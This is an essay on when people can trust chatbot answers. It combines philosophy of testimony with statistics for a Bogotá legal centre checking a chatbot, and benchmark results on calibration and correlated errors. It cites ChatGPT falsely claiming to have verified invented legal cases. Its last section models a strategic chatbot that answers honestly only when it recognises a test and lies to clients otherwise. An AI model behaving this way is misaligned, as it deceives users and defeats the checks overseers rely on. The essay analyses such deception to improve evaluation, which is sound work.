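Stella reliably says true things because she follows the textbook. Pupils who checked her lessons against other books would find an excellent track record but learn nothing about her beliefs. That record would apply only while she kept to the textbook, and a pupil who asked for her own opinion after class might get a very different answer. Similarly, a shop's chatbot that copies its statements from an accurate product page would build up a good track record regardless of what it would have said about the camera without the page.

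Lackey also has a case in which the speaker believes what she says but isn't justified in believing it. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred about it. The doctor's warning is a defeater, a reason for her to doubt what she saw, and she has no answer to it. Fred has never heard of the drops and has good reason to trust Persia, so he seems justified in believing there was a badger even though she isn't. This counts against Burge's view that a listener's belief rests on whatever evidence the speaker has.

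### Why people get the benefit of the doubt

If people deserve a presumption of truth, something about them must justify it, and a chatbot may not have that feature. Reid grounds the presumption in human nature. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) describes Ernest Sosa's related argument that we may rely by default on our senses, which evolution gave us, but have to gain support for an instrument's reliability by using it. For example, trusting a new fuel gauge completely on the first day is riskier than trusting one's eyes.

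A chatbot's closest equivalent to human nature is its training, which may dispose it to state truths. But training on human ratings can also favour answers that people merely like. Which disposition a particular chatbot has is an empirical question, so Reid's argument can't simply be applied to chatbots.

Accountability is another possible reason to believe a speaker who has no track record. Fricker writes that "a teller is normatively responsible for the truth of what she asserts". Other people can blame her if she is careless or lies, and may stop listening to her. The historian Steven Shapin found that social standing also gave people a reason for trust in seventeenth-century English science. They took a gentleman's word partly because he was free of the economic pressures that might tempt a merchant to lie. By that standard, people would have little reason to take the word of a chatbot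 that a shop has told to close the sale.

Some philosophers think that a speaker who tells you something gives you a personal assurance, which helps justify your belief even though it isn't evidence. Lackey objects with a case in which a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears. The friend has assured only you, but if Evelyn knows as much about him as you do, her belief seems just as well supported as yours. If Lackey is right, a chatbot's inability to give real assurances matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the shop is open.

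### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Accountability is also central to the dispute over whether chatbots make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and others can sanction the entity. The outputs of a model trained only to predict text don't have this function. Further training for correctness may give them that function, but others still can't sanction the model.

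*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out three conditions for what Butlin and Viebahn call sanction. Others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings makes its answers sensitive to their judgements. But there is little reason to think that a bad reputation harms the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

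The button can still make the thermometer's readings more accurate. We have one less reason to presume that a speaker is honest if a bad reputation can't hurt it, but we can still check its answers and find that they are usually right.

Perhaps a person or company can take the responsibility instead. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says in the shop. A police department can also take responsibility for the traffic fines its AI system issues. Williams and Bayne think this works badly for general-purpose chatbots, because an algorithm generates the text and usually no particular person is speaking through it. When someone does take responsibility for the answers, users have some reason to trust them. For example, a shop that refunds every camera its chatbot wrongly described as waterproof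 has a financial reason to keep the chatbot accurate about cameras.

Williams and Bayne reject a simple yes or no answer to whether chatbots make assertions. Chatbots inform people, switch between stating facts and telling stories, and can defend or withdraw a claim when challenged. But it is doubtful that they fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their listeners think, or are subject to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Her parents learn where she went, though she may not fully meet any of these conditions. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots are capable of it too.

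Adults can learn from a child without first deciding exactly when she begins to assert things. Williams and Bayne note that adults may put more faith in what she says as she gets older and proves more reliable. People can take the same gradual approach with chatbots.

Mallory, who thinks that conversations with chatbots are make-believe, separates the question of whether we can trust a chatbot from whether it asserts anything. A user can learn from Siri that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, but she can't learn it from a Ouija board. On Mallory's view neither of them literally says anything, and the difference is in how they produce their outputs. A pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, but we can trust it because its results are reliably correct. Whether to trust a chatbot depends on details such as its architecture, its training data and how open it is to testing by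 outsiders. Williams and Bayne object that chatbots are closer to real speakers than Mallory's comparison with calculators suggests. Even if they are right, his point about trust still holds, because real speakers can also be unreliable.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for what people learn from AI systems, because the source is a machine, as with an instrument, but the content is a sentence, as with testimony. Theories of instruments mostly cover signals, such as the needle of a fuel gauge, while theories of testimony cover sentences but usually assume a human speaker who has intentions, bears responsibility and can be an object of trust. Fricker calls automated train announcements fake testimony for similar reasons. Freiman also rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the collective testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, because those people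 never intended to testify to what it says.

The classification matters if it settles who has to justify what. If a chatbot's answer is testimony, a non-reductionist might say that a user can believe it by default. If it is more like an instrument reading, Sosa's account requires prior experience with the instrument. Freiman's new category involves looking at both the sentence and the technology behind it, but doesn't settle how much evidence a user needs before believing the sentence.

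### Judging a chatbot like an unfamiliar website

People trust some machines without much thought. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives the example of an online shop that lists a product as out of stock. Magnus believes the listing but would not be shocked if it were wrong. The question is whether a chatbot deserves even this much trust. Magnus argues that most of the methods we use to judge unfamiliar sources do not work well on chatbots.

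We often believe a source because of its authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have any, because it represents how people talk and has no independent grasp of what they talk about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it couldn't access.

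Style is another clue. A person who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the language and the knowledge together. But a language model can learn the style without the knowledge. We can also ask whether a claim is plausible, but Magnus thinks that with a chatbot this only helps us reject absurd answers. Comparing several sources does little good if they are all chatbots, and if the others are traditional sources, it isn't clear why we need the chatbot.

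Magnus's discussion of calibration bears most directly on track records. By calibration he means checking a source on what you already know, so that you can trust it on what you don't. He asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and it sometimes gave a pretty good answer. Then he asked about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers, and the answers were often terrible. One said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, even though the name includes Rudner and Douglas.

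It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where yours does, so her correct answers on topics you know are evidence that you can trust her on others. A chatbot's reliability on one topic is much weaker evidence of its reliability on the next. Testing it may even cause the mistake. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it answered that it had no information about it. It invented answers after he had asked about inductive risk, as a careful user would have done to test it. Developers also change their systems between conversations, so an old track record may be for a system that no longer exists.

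Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and parts of the argument are out of date. Many chatbots can now search databases. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which changing a model's internal state made it treat false statements as true, which fits poorly with Magnus's claim that a chatbot models only discourse. Magnus also claims that a chatbot's expressions of confidence are unrelated to its claims, which is too strong for the capable models whose stated probabilities predicted their decisions.

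The argument about calibration has held up better. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) still describes models that perform impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on similar ones. But this is only a reason not to extend a track record to new topics. A shop that checks its chatbot's answers to typical questions about cameras, each in a fresh conversation, can use the results to judge further answers of the same kind, provided it checks enough of them and the system stays the same.

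### Knowing how the answers come about

A user who trusts a system on topics that haven't been checked needs some reason to expect it to be right there too. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, looks for that reason in the ways a system can detect and correct its mistakes. If the statement "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" comes from a calibrated laboratory instrument, logs, standard samples and later checks can expose an error. If a language model writes it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, nothing about the sample has influenced the answer. The statement means the same in both cases and may be true in both, but only the instrument gives us much reason to expect the next reading to be right.

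A model trained only on text can inherit corrections that people made before its training, such as a revised scientific figure that later texts repeated. It can't take account of anything that changes afterwards. Tools can give a model current feedback. For example, a model that runs the program it wrote can use the error message to fix a fault, which a model that only writes the program can't do.

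Reynolds predicts from this that search tools should help most with questions where a record is missing, and that checking answers for consistency should help most where answers are incoherent. Training on human preferences should improve conversation before it improves accuracy. If each of these improved every kind of task equally, that would count against the account. If the account is right, it also gives users a better way to extend a track record. A chatbot that reads the current product page can correct an outdated specification, so its success with one camera's specification is some reason to trust it about another's, but not about a manufacturing fault that the page doesn't mention.

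Such an account can replace a track record on a new topic, but someone still has to show that the system really consults the page and that the page is usually right. This means checking each part of the process instead of the final answers.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want both kinds of evidence. They propose that before wide deployment a system should meet agreed thresholds of competence for each field, in tests supervised by experts. The system should also lay out its evidence and reasoning so that others can show where it went wrong, and be honest about the limits of its knowledge. If AI systems come to know more than people in some field, testers may have to judge how a system reaches its answers, for example whether its reasoning is consistent and its claims are testable. But models' written reasoning today can be a plausible-sounding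 explanation for an answer they had already reached, as Marchal and colleagues also say, and a poor explanation is least likely to be caught where nobody can check the answer.

Karnatak and colleagues agree that accuracy is necessary but don't think it is enough. Two professionals may accept the same correct answer, one after examining the evidence and the other because the interface looks confident. A test of accuracy would treat them alike, although the second is uncomfortably like Quinn. Karnatak and colleagues therefore require a system to signal its limits, let users inspect and contest its answers, and take users' own knowledge and experience seriously. They intend these conditions for high-stakes work such as law and medicine. The conditions would be too strict as a general rule, since most people can't inspect how a calculator works and are still right to rely on it.

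### When a user needs a record

The table applies these positions to a user deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer, a question most of them were not designed to address.

| Position | Role of a track record |
|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Needed for testimony in general, which would have to include chatbots |
| Local reductionism | Usually needed, unless the user has other first-hand reasons to trust this chatbot on this subject |
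| Non-reductionism | Unnecessary if the presumption covers chatbots and the user has no reason for doubt |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Helpful as one of the user's reasons, but the chatbot must also be reliable in fact |
| Sosa's account of instruments | Needed |
| Mallory | Replaceable in principle by knowledge of the system's design and training |
| Butlin and Viebahn, Williams and Bayne, Freiman | Left open by their accounts of assertion and testimony |
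| Magnus | Of limited help, because success on one topic may not extend to the next |
| Reynolds | Partly replaceable by knowing which errors the system can detect and correct |
| Marchal and colleagues | Needed before wide deployment, along with reasoning that others can check |
| Karnatak and colleagues | Needed as evidence of accuracy, but not sufficient |

Non-reductionists allow a hearer to believe a speaker without a track record if the hearer has no reason for doubt, but chatbot users often do have one. Ren and colleagues found that a prompt can make a model contradict its own neutral answers. A customer who knows this, and knows that shops write hidden instructions, has a reason to doubt what the chatbot says about the camera. A record of checked answers from the same shop's chatbot would be a good way to remove that doubt. Even a non-reductionist may therefore need a track record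 after reading about how chatbots behave.

Reductionists have a different problem, which is that few users compile a chatbot's track record themselves. A user might instead read that it scored 90 per cent on a benchmark, but that report is itself testimony. She has to trust the developer who published the score or the outside tester who confirmed it. This forms a chain of testimony like the one from Alice to Bill to Carly. A local reductionist can end the chain by checking some of the chatbot's answers herself, or by finding first-hand reasons to trust whoever checked them.

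## How many checked answers does a given level of trust need?

A listener who wants her own record of a system's accuracy has to check some of its answers, which takes time. Suppose a legal advice centre in Bogotá uses a chatbot to answer its clients' questions. Each week the centre's lawyers pick some of the answers at random and look up the law themselves. How many they need to check depends on how low an error rate they want to establish. How far they can rely on any one answer also depends on how likely the claim was to be true before the chatbot made it. The calculations here assume that the chatbot answers the same way whether or not anyone will check.

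### What one report is worth

Suppose the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct. A client asks whether she has missed the deadline for a claim, and in the centre's experience half the people who ask this have missed it. Out of 10,000 such clients, the chatbot will say "yes" to 4,750 of the 5,000 who missed the deadline and to 250 of the 5,000 who didn't. Its "yes" therefore raises the probability that she missed the deadline from 50 to 95 per cent.

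Another client has read on social media that Congress abolished the deadline last week. If only 1 per cent of such rumours are true, then out of 10,000 rumours the chatbot will confirm 95 of the 100 true ones and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Wrong reports outnumber right ones, as with the white ball in Laplace's urn, so the chatbot's "yes" raises the probability that the rumour is true from 1 per cent to only about 16 per cent.

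Both results follow from Bayes' rule. If *q* is the chance that the source is right, then

odds after the report = odds before the report × *q*/(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.95, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19. Even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, and odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, or 16 per cent. After a "yes", the claim is more likely true than false only if its probability beforehand was higher than the source's error rate, here 5 per cent.

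David Hume applied much the same standard to miracles in 1748. He argued that testimony can't establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If a miracle has a probability of one in a million and the witness is wrong one time in a thousand, the testimony raises the miracle's probability to only about 0.1 per cent. Hume didn't use numerical probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later philosophers, including David Owen and Alvin Goldman, who used Bayes' rule to analyse how a hearer gains reasons to believe a speaker.

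Unlikely claims are easier to believe when a question has many possible answers. If a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, readers are right to believe it, even though that number had only one chance in a million of winning. A misprint could have produced any of the other numbers, so it would hardly ever produce this one. If the newspaper is right 95 per cent of the time and its misprints are spread evenly, the printed number is 95 per cent likely to be correct.

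A chatbot that names one article out of a long legal code would benefit in the same way if its mistakes were spread evenly, but they may not be. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If a chatbot is especially likely to choose a particular article by mistake, its naming that article is weaker evidence than the lottery calculation implies.

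### What a clean record shows

Now suppose the lawyers don't know the chatbot's error rate. They check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. If the error rate is *e*, and each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that *n* answers are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A chatbot with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore have a record this good less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate.

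To find the bound for any number of checks, we set (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe after a series of operations without complications. Drug companies use it for side effects that no patient had in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

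The table gives the exact numbers, and the time they would take if each check took a lawyer ten minutes.

| Claim about the error rate | Checks needed, all without error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| Under 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| Under 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

Making the claim ten times stronger takes about ten times as many checks. The checks in the last row would take one lawyer almost three years of full-time work.

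A chatbot needs an error rate well below 1 per cent to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that averages one mistake in 200 answers meets the claim, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 checks without a mistake. If the lawyers find one error in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, and they would need about 470 checks in total, with no second error, to bring it below 1 per cent. They can't restart the count after each error, because even a poor chatbot would eventually produce 300 correct answers in a row.

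The 95 per cent is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular chatbot errs less than 1 per cent of the time. To calculate that probability, the lawyers also need to state what error rate they expected before checking any answers. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using all the available information for this, and warn that ignoring it for the sake of caution may backfire.

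For example, a lawyer who initially treats every error rate as equally likely should expect an error rate of 1/302, or 0.33 per cent, after 300 checks with no errors. If the centre's earlier chatbots got about one answer in ten wrong, and she starts instead from that experience, giving it the same weight as 20 checks with two errors, she should expect 2/320, or 0.63 per cent, which is nearly twice as high.

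### Why testing alone can't support extreme claims

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

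Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an observer who has no other information, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. For even odds that it will last another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, after 30,000 checked answers have all been correct, the chance that the next 30,000 will all be correct is only about half. A computer can produce that many answers quickly, but the lawyers still have to check them.

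Combining testing with other kinds of evidence justifies somewhat more confidence than testing alone, but not enough to reach the extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini consider the record of the method used to build the software. If the method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed again with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next product misses its target. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the program, which may not match the real program and its surroundings. A thousand hours of testing can justify the conclusion that a program will probably run for a million hours only if the tester practically believed it beforehand.

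According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The practical solution is to avoid depending on a claim of extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate safeguards. Similarly, the legal centre can have a lawyer confirm every deadline before a client relies on it. If the chatbot gets 1 per cent of deadlines wrong and the lawyer misses 2 per cent of those mistakes, only one client in 5,000 receives a wrong deadline, a level of reliability that a few hundred checks could not have shown for the chatbot alone.

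### Which answers does the record cover?

Three hundred clean checks support an error rate of "under 1 per cent" only for answers like the ones the lawyers sampled. If 290 of the 300 questions were about employment and ten were about administrative law, the upper bound on the error rate for administrative law would be 26 per cent, because only ten checks covered it. Manrique and colleagues found that models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law varied by field, averaging 81 per cent in labour law but 71 per cent in administrative and in procedural law.

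A rate's reference class is the group of answers it describes. The lawyers could divide administrative law further, into tax appeals and public contracts, and then by type of client. Each division makes the answers in a class more alike but leaves fewer checked ones, until a class contains only the client's new question and no checked answers. No formula determines where to stop. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same problem when they asked whether software for landing a plane automatically was similar enough to software for steering it, and they found no convincing measure of similarity. The lawyers can at least separate subjects in which they have already seen different error rates, and check more answers where a mistake would do the most harm.

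People also tend to check the answers that are easy to check. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether an article exists, but may not learn whether a client would win her case until a court decides years later. If lawyers skip the questions that are slow to settle, the record will mostly cover answers that matter less.

The form of the question also matters. In the Colombian test, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When models had to write their own answers, two judge models scored them from 0 to 1 against an expert's answer, and no model averaged more than 0.451. That score combines factual agreement with similarity of meaning, so it doesn't mean that 45 per cent of the answers were right. But only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. The two kinds of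 question ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). A multiple-choice test can therefore help the centre choose a chatbot, but it doesn't show how far to trust what the chatbot writes to clients. Manrique and colleagues tested the models without internet access, so a chatbot that can look up the current law may do better.

Checkers also can't establish an error rate lower than their own. If the centre's lawyers misjudge one answer in 100, they can't show that the chatbot errs less than once in 10,000. Experts reviewed the Colombian questions in several stages, yet one multiple-choice option still read "thirty percent (10%)", and some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received.

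A record can also go out of date when the developer updates the model or the centre changes its prompt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and they see no way to rule this out except by running the new version for a long time without a failure. After an update, the lawyers can easily ask the old questions again, since they already know the answers. This would reveal a general decline, but not a new mistake on a subject they had never checked.

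### When one model checks another

With 30,000 answers to check, the centre may want a second model to check them. This is reasonable if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do, using more than 350 in total. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

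Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A more accurate checker may therefore share more of its remaining mistakes with the model it checks. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers.

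Suppose the centre's chatbot and a second model each get 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong, and the centre accepts an answer only when they agree. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would share a wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent of questions, and only 0.4 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. Now suppose the second model also fails on half of the questions the chatbot gets wrong, and when both fail they choose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, as in the Colombian test. Then 4.9 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, about twelve times the share if their mistakes were independent.

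Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. When Manrique and colleagues took the majority answer of all 15 models, it was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke.

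Kim and colleagues also used models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models. To correct for this, the centre's lawyers would have to check a sample of the second model's verdicts by hand. That takes fewer hours than checking every answer, but the 3/*n* rule applies to their sample too. If they check 300 answers that the second model approved and find no mistakes, they can claim an error rate under 1 per cent for approved answers, even if the second model has approved 30,000.

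### Confidence as a guide to particular answers

A client can't tell from an average error rate whether the answer she received is wrong, which is one reason Karnatak and colleagues want systems to signal their limits. A stated confidence level can help if the system is well calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are true, and likewise at every other level.

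A chatbot can be well calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to check. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions and get 810 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 81 per cent. The second gives 600 answers 95 per cent, of which 570 are right, and 400 answers 60 per cent, of which 240 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a user has time to check only 400 answers, they should check the second chatbot's less confident ones, which leaves 30 mistakes among the rest. The first chatbot is equally confident in every answer, so the user can only check 400 at random, which leaves about 114 mistakes.

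Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence doesn't help tell them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The first chatbot scores 0.5, and the second scores higher.

The lawyers have to check the confidence figures as well, and each level of confidence is its own reference class. If the chatbot says it is 99 per cent sure, they would need to check about 300 answers at that level and find no errors before they could claim that at least 99 per cent of such answers are right. A poorly calibrated chatbot can still be useful. If a record shows that its "90 per cent" answers are right 70 per cent of the time, the lawyers can read 90 as 70, as long as the kind of question and the system stay the same.

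### How 2026 models score

That correction helps less when a model is almost equally sure of everything. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared the confidence of models from six labs with their accuracy. In the "clean" condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence between 90 and 100 per cent. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5 per cent, but only 82.9 per cent were right. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 89 per cent, still far below 98.5. The result was similar when the evidence was buried, and only five answers in that condition had a confidence from 60 to 89 per cent. A user can learn to read this model's 98 per cent as about 82, but can't learn from it which answers to doubt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and slightly overconfident in the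 other.

Some models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for their confidence on a small, private set of multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, this time as a penalty, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a score of 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, with 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, but not always with newer models.

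Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied a harder kind of prediction. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving, and gave its probability of success for each. The researchers removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were somewhat useful for ranking unsolved problems. The AUROC measures how well the model predicts its own success, not whether it is right about a deadline.

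*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides the most current broad results on factual knowledge. It describes a test designed for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were difficult for leading models. The models had no search tools and were instructed in the prompt that not answering was better than answering wrongly. Another model graded their answers by comparing them with reference answers, so the grading did not depend on that model's own knowledge of the facts.

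The main score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. At launch in November 2025, only three models scored above 0, and the best score was 4.8. By early September 2026, the highest score listed on the *AA-Omniscience* page was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. The company then removed questions that had become too easy. Scores on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with those on the old one. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

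Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68 per cent of all questions correctly. Since its main score was 46, it must have answered 22 per cent incorrectly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent, and the other figures in the table follow from that rate and its score of 54.

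| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | about 586 |
| Incorrect | about 220 | about 46 |
| Partly correct or not answered | about 100 | about 368 |
| Correct answers as a share of correct and incorrect ones | 76% | 93% |

Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible and can recognise the wrong ones would do better with Fable 5.1. A client who believes whatever the chatbot tells her would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon, because it declines to answer, or answers only in part, questions that Fable 5.1 would often get wrong.

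There is little sign that models gained from training on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by 0.2 points on average. But the legal centre can't take 7 per cent as Gemini 4 Carbon's error rate for its own clients. The questions are unusually hard, the models had no access to current law, and few clients ask for a single exact fact. The centre can use the scores to decide which model to try first, but it needs its lawyers' checks to find out how often that model misleads clients in Bogotá.

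## What is a good record worth if the system can tell when it is checked?

Before the legal advice centre in Bogotá lets clients use its chatbot, the centre's lawyers might test it with 300 questions of their own. If all 300 answers are right, the lawyers can put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the error rate, but only for questions like the ones they asked. If the chatbot can tell a lawyer's test question from a client's real one, it may answer the two differently. Its test record is then a poor guide to its answers to clients, and a worse one the more often it would recognise a test.

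### How clean checks separate two kinds of speaker

Suppose the chatbot is either sincere or strategic. A sincere chatbot always says what it believes, while a strategic one does so only when it recognises a check and lies otherwise. Let *r* be the probability that the strategic chatbot recognises a given check. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both kinds know the law perfectly and that the lawyers spot every lie.

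The sincere chatbot then passes every check. The strategic one passes *n* checks only if it recognises all of them, which has a probability of *r*ⁿ if it recognises each one independently of the others. By Bayes' rule,

odds of sincerity after *n* clean checks = odds before × 1/*r*ⁿ.

If *r* is 0.9, one clean check multiplies the odds by 1.11, ten multiply them by 2.9, and 44 multiply them by slightly more than 100. After 44 clean checks, a lawyer who first thought the two kinds equally likely would be 99 per cent confident that the chatbot is sincere, but one who started with odds of 1 to 99 would only reach about even odds.

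To multiply the odds by *K*, the lawyers need ln *K* / ln(1/*r*) clean checks. When *r* is near 1, this is close to ln *K* / (1 − *r*).

| *r* | Clean checks that multiply the odds by 100 | Effect of 300 clean checks on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | more than a trillion times higher |
| 0.9 | 44 | more than a trillion times higher |
| 0.99 | 458 | 20 times higher |
| 0.999 | about 4,600 | 1.35 times higher |
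| 1 | no number is enough | no change |

The 3/*n* bound still holds for the checked answers. A strategic chatbot with an *r* of 0.99 lies in only 1 per cent of the lawyers' checks, but it lies to every client.

A failed check is much more informative. Under these assumptions, a single lie proves that the chatbot isn't sincere, whatever the value of *r*.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption most likely to fail is that the checks are independent. If the lawyers send all their test questions from the same office account, a chatbot that notices the account will recognise every check. If a strategic chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the whole batch and a 10 per cent chance of recognising none of it, it passes all 44 checks with a probability of 0.9. Passing them all then multiplies the odds of sincerity by only 1.11, the same as passing one check.

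The lawyers also don't know *r*. Say they are 95 per cent sure that it is 0.9, but allow a 5 per cent chance that the chatbot recognises everything. The chance that a strategic chatbot has a clean record is then

0.95 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.05,

which never falls below 0.05. The odds of sincerity can therefore never grow more than twentyfold, even after a million clean checks. If the lawyers instead consider every value of *r* from 0 to 1 equally likely, *n* clean checks multiply the odds by *n* + 1, so they need 99 checks to multiply them by 100.

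A strategic chatbot needn't lie at every opportunity, and the lawyers may miss some of its lies. If it lies on a share *h* of the checks it doesn't recognise, and the lawyers catch a share *d* of those lies, it passes each check with a probability of

1 − (1 − *r*)*hd*.

Suppose a chatbot recognises 90 per cent of checks and answers those honestly. If it lies on a fifth of the rest and is caught in half of those lies, it has a 99 per cent chance of passing each check. A chatbot that recognises 99 per cent of checks, lies on all the others and is always caught has the same chance of passing, so the two are equally hard to expose.

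Honest mistakes also make the checks less informative. Suppose both kinds of chatbot have false beliefs about 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and *r* is 0.9. The sincere one answers 95 per cent of the checks correctly and the strategic one 86 per cent, so a right answer multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.10. A wrong answer no longer proves that the chatbot lied, but it divides the odds by 2.8, enough to cancel about ten right answers.

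### What a speaker with other interests can credibly say

The strategic chatbot in this calculation lies whenever it thinks it can. But many speakers' interests partly agree with the listener's, so even their unchecked statements can be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can convey. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both.

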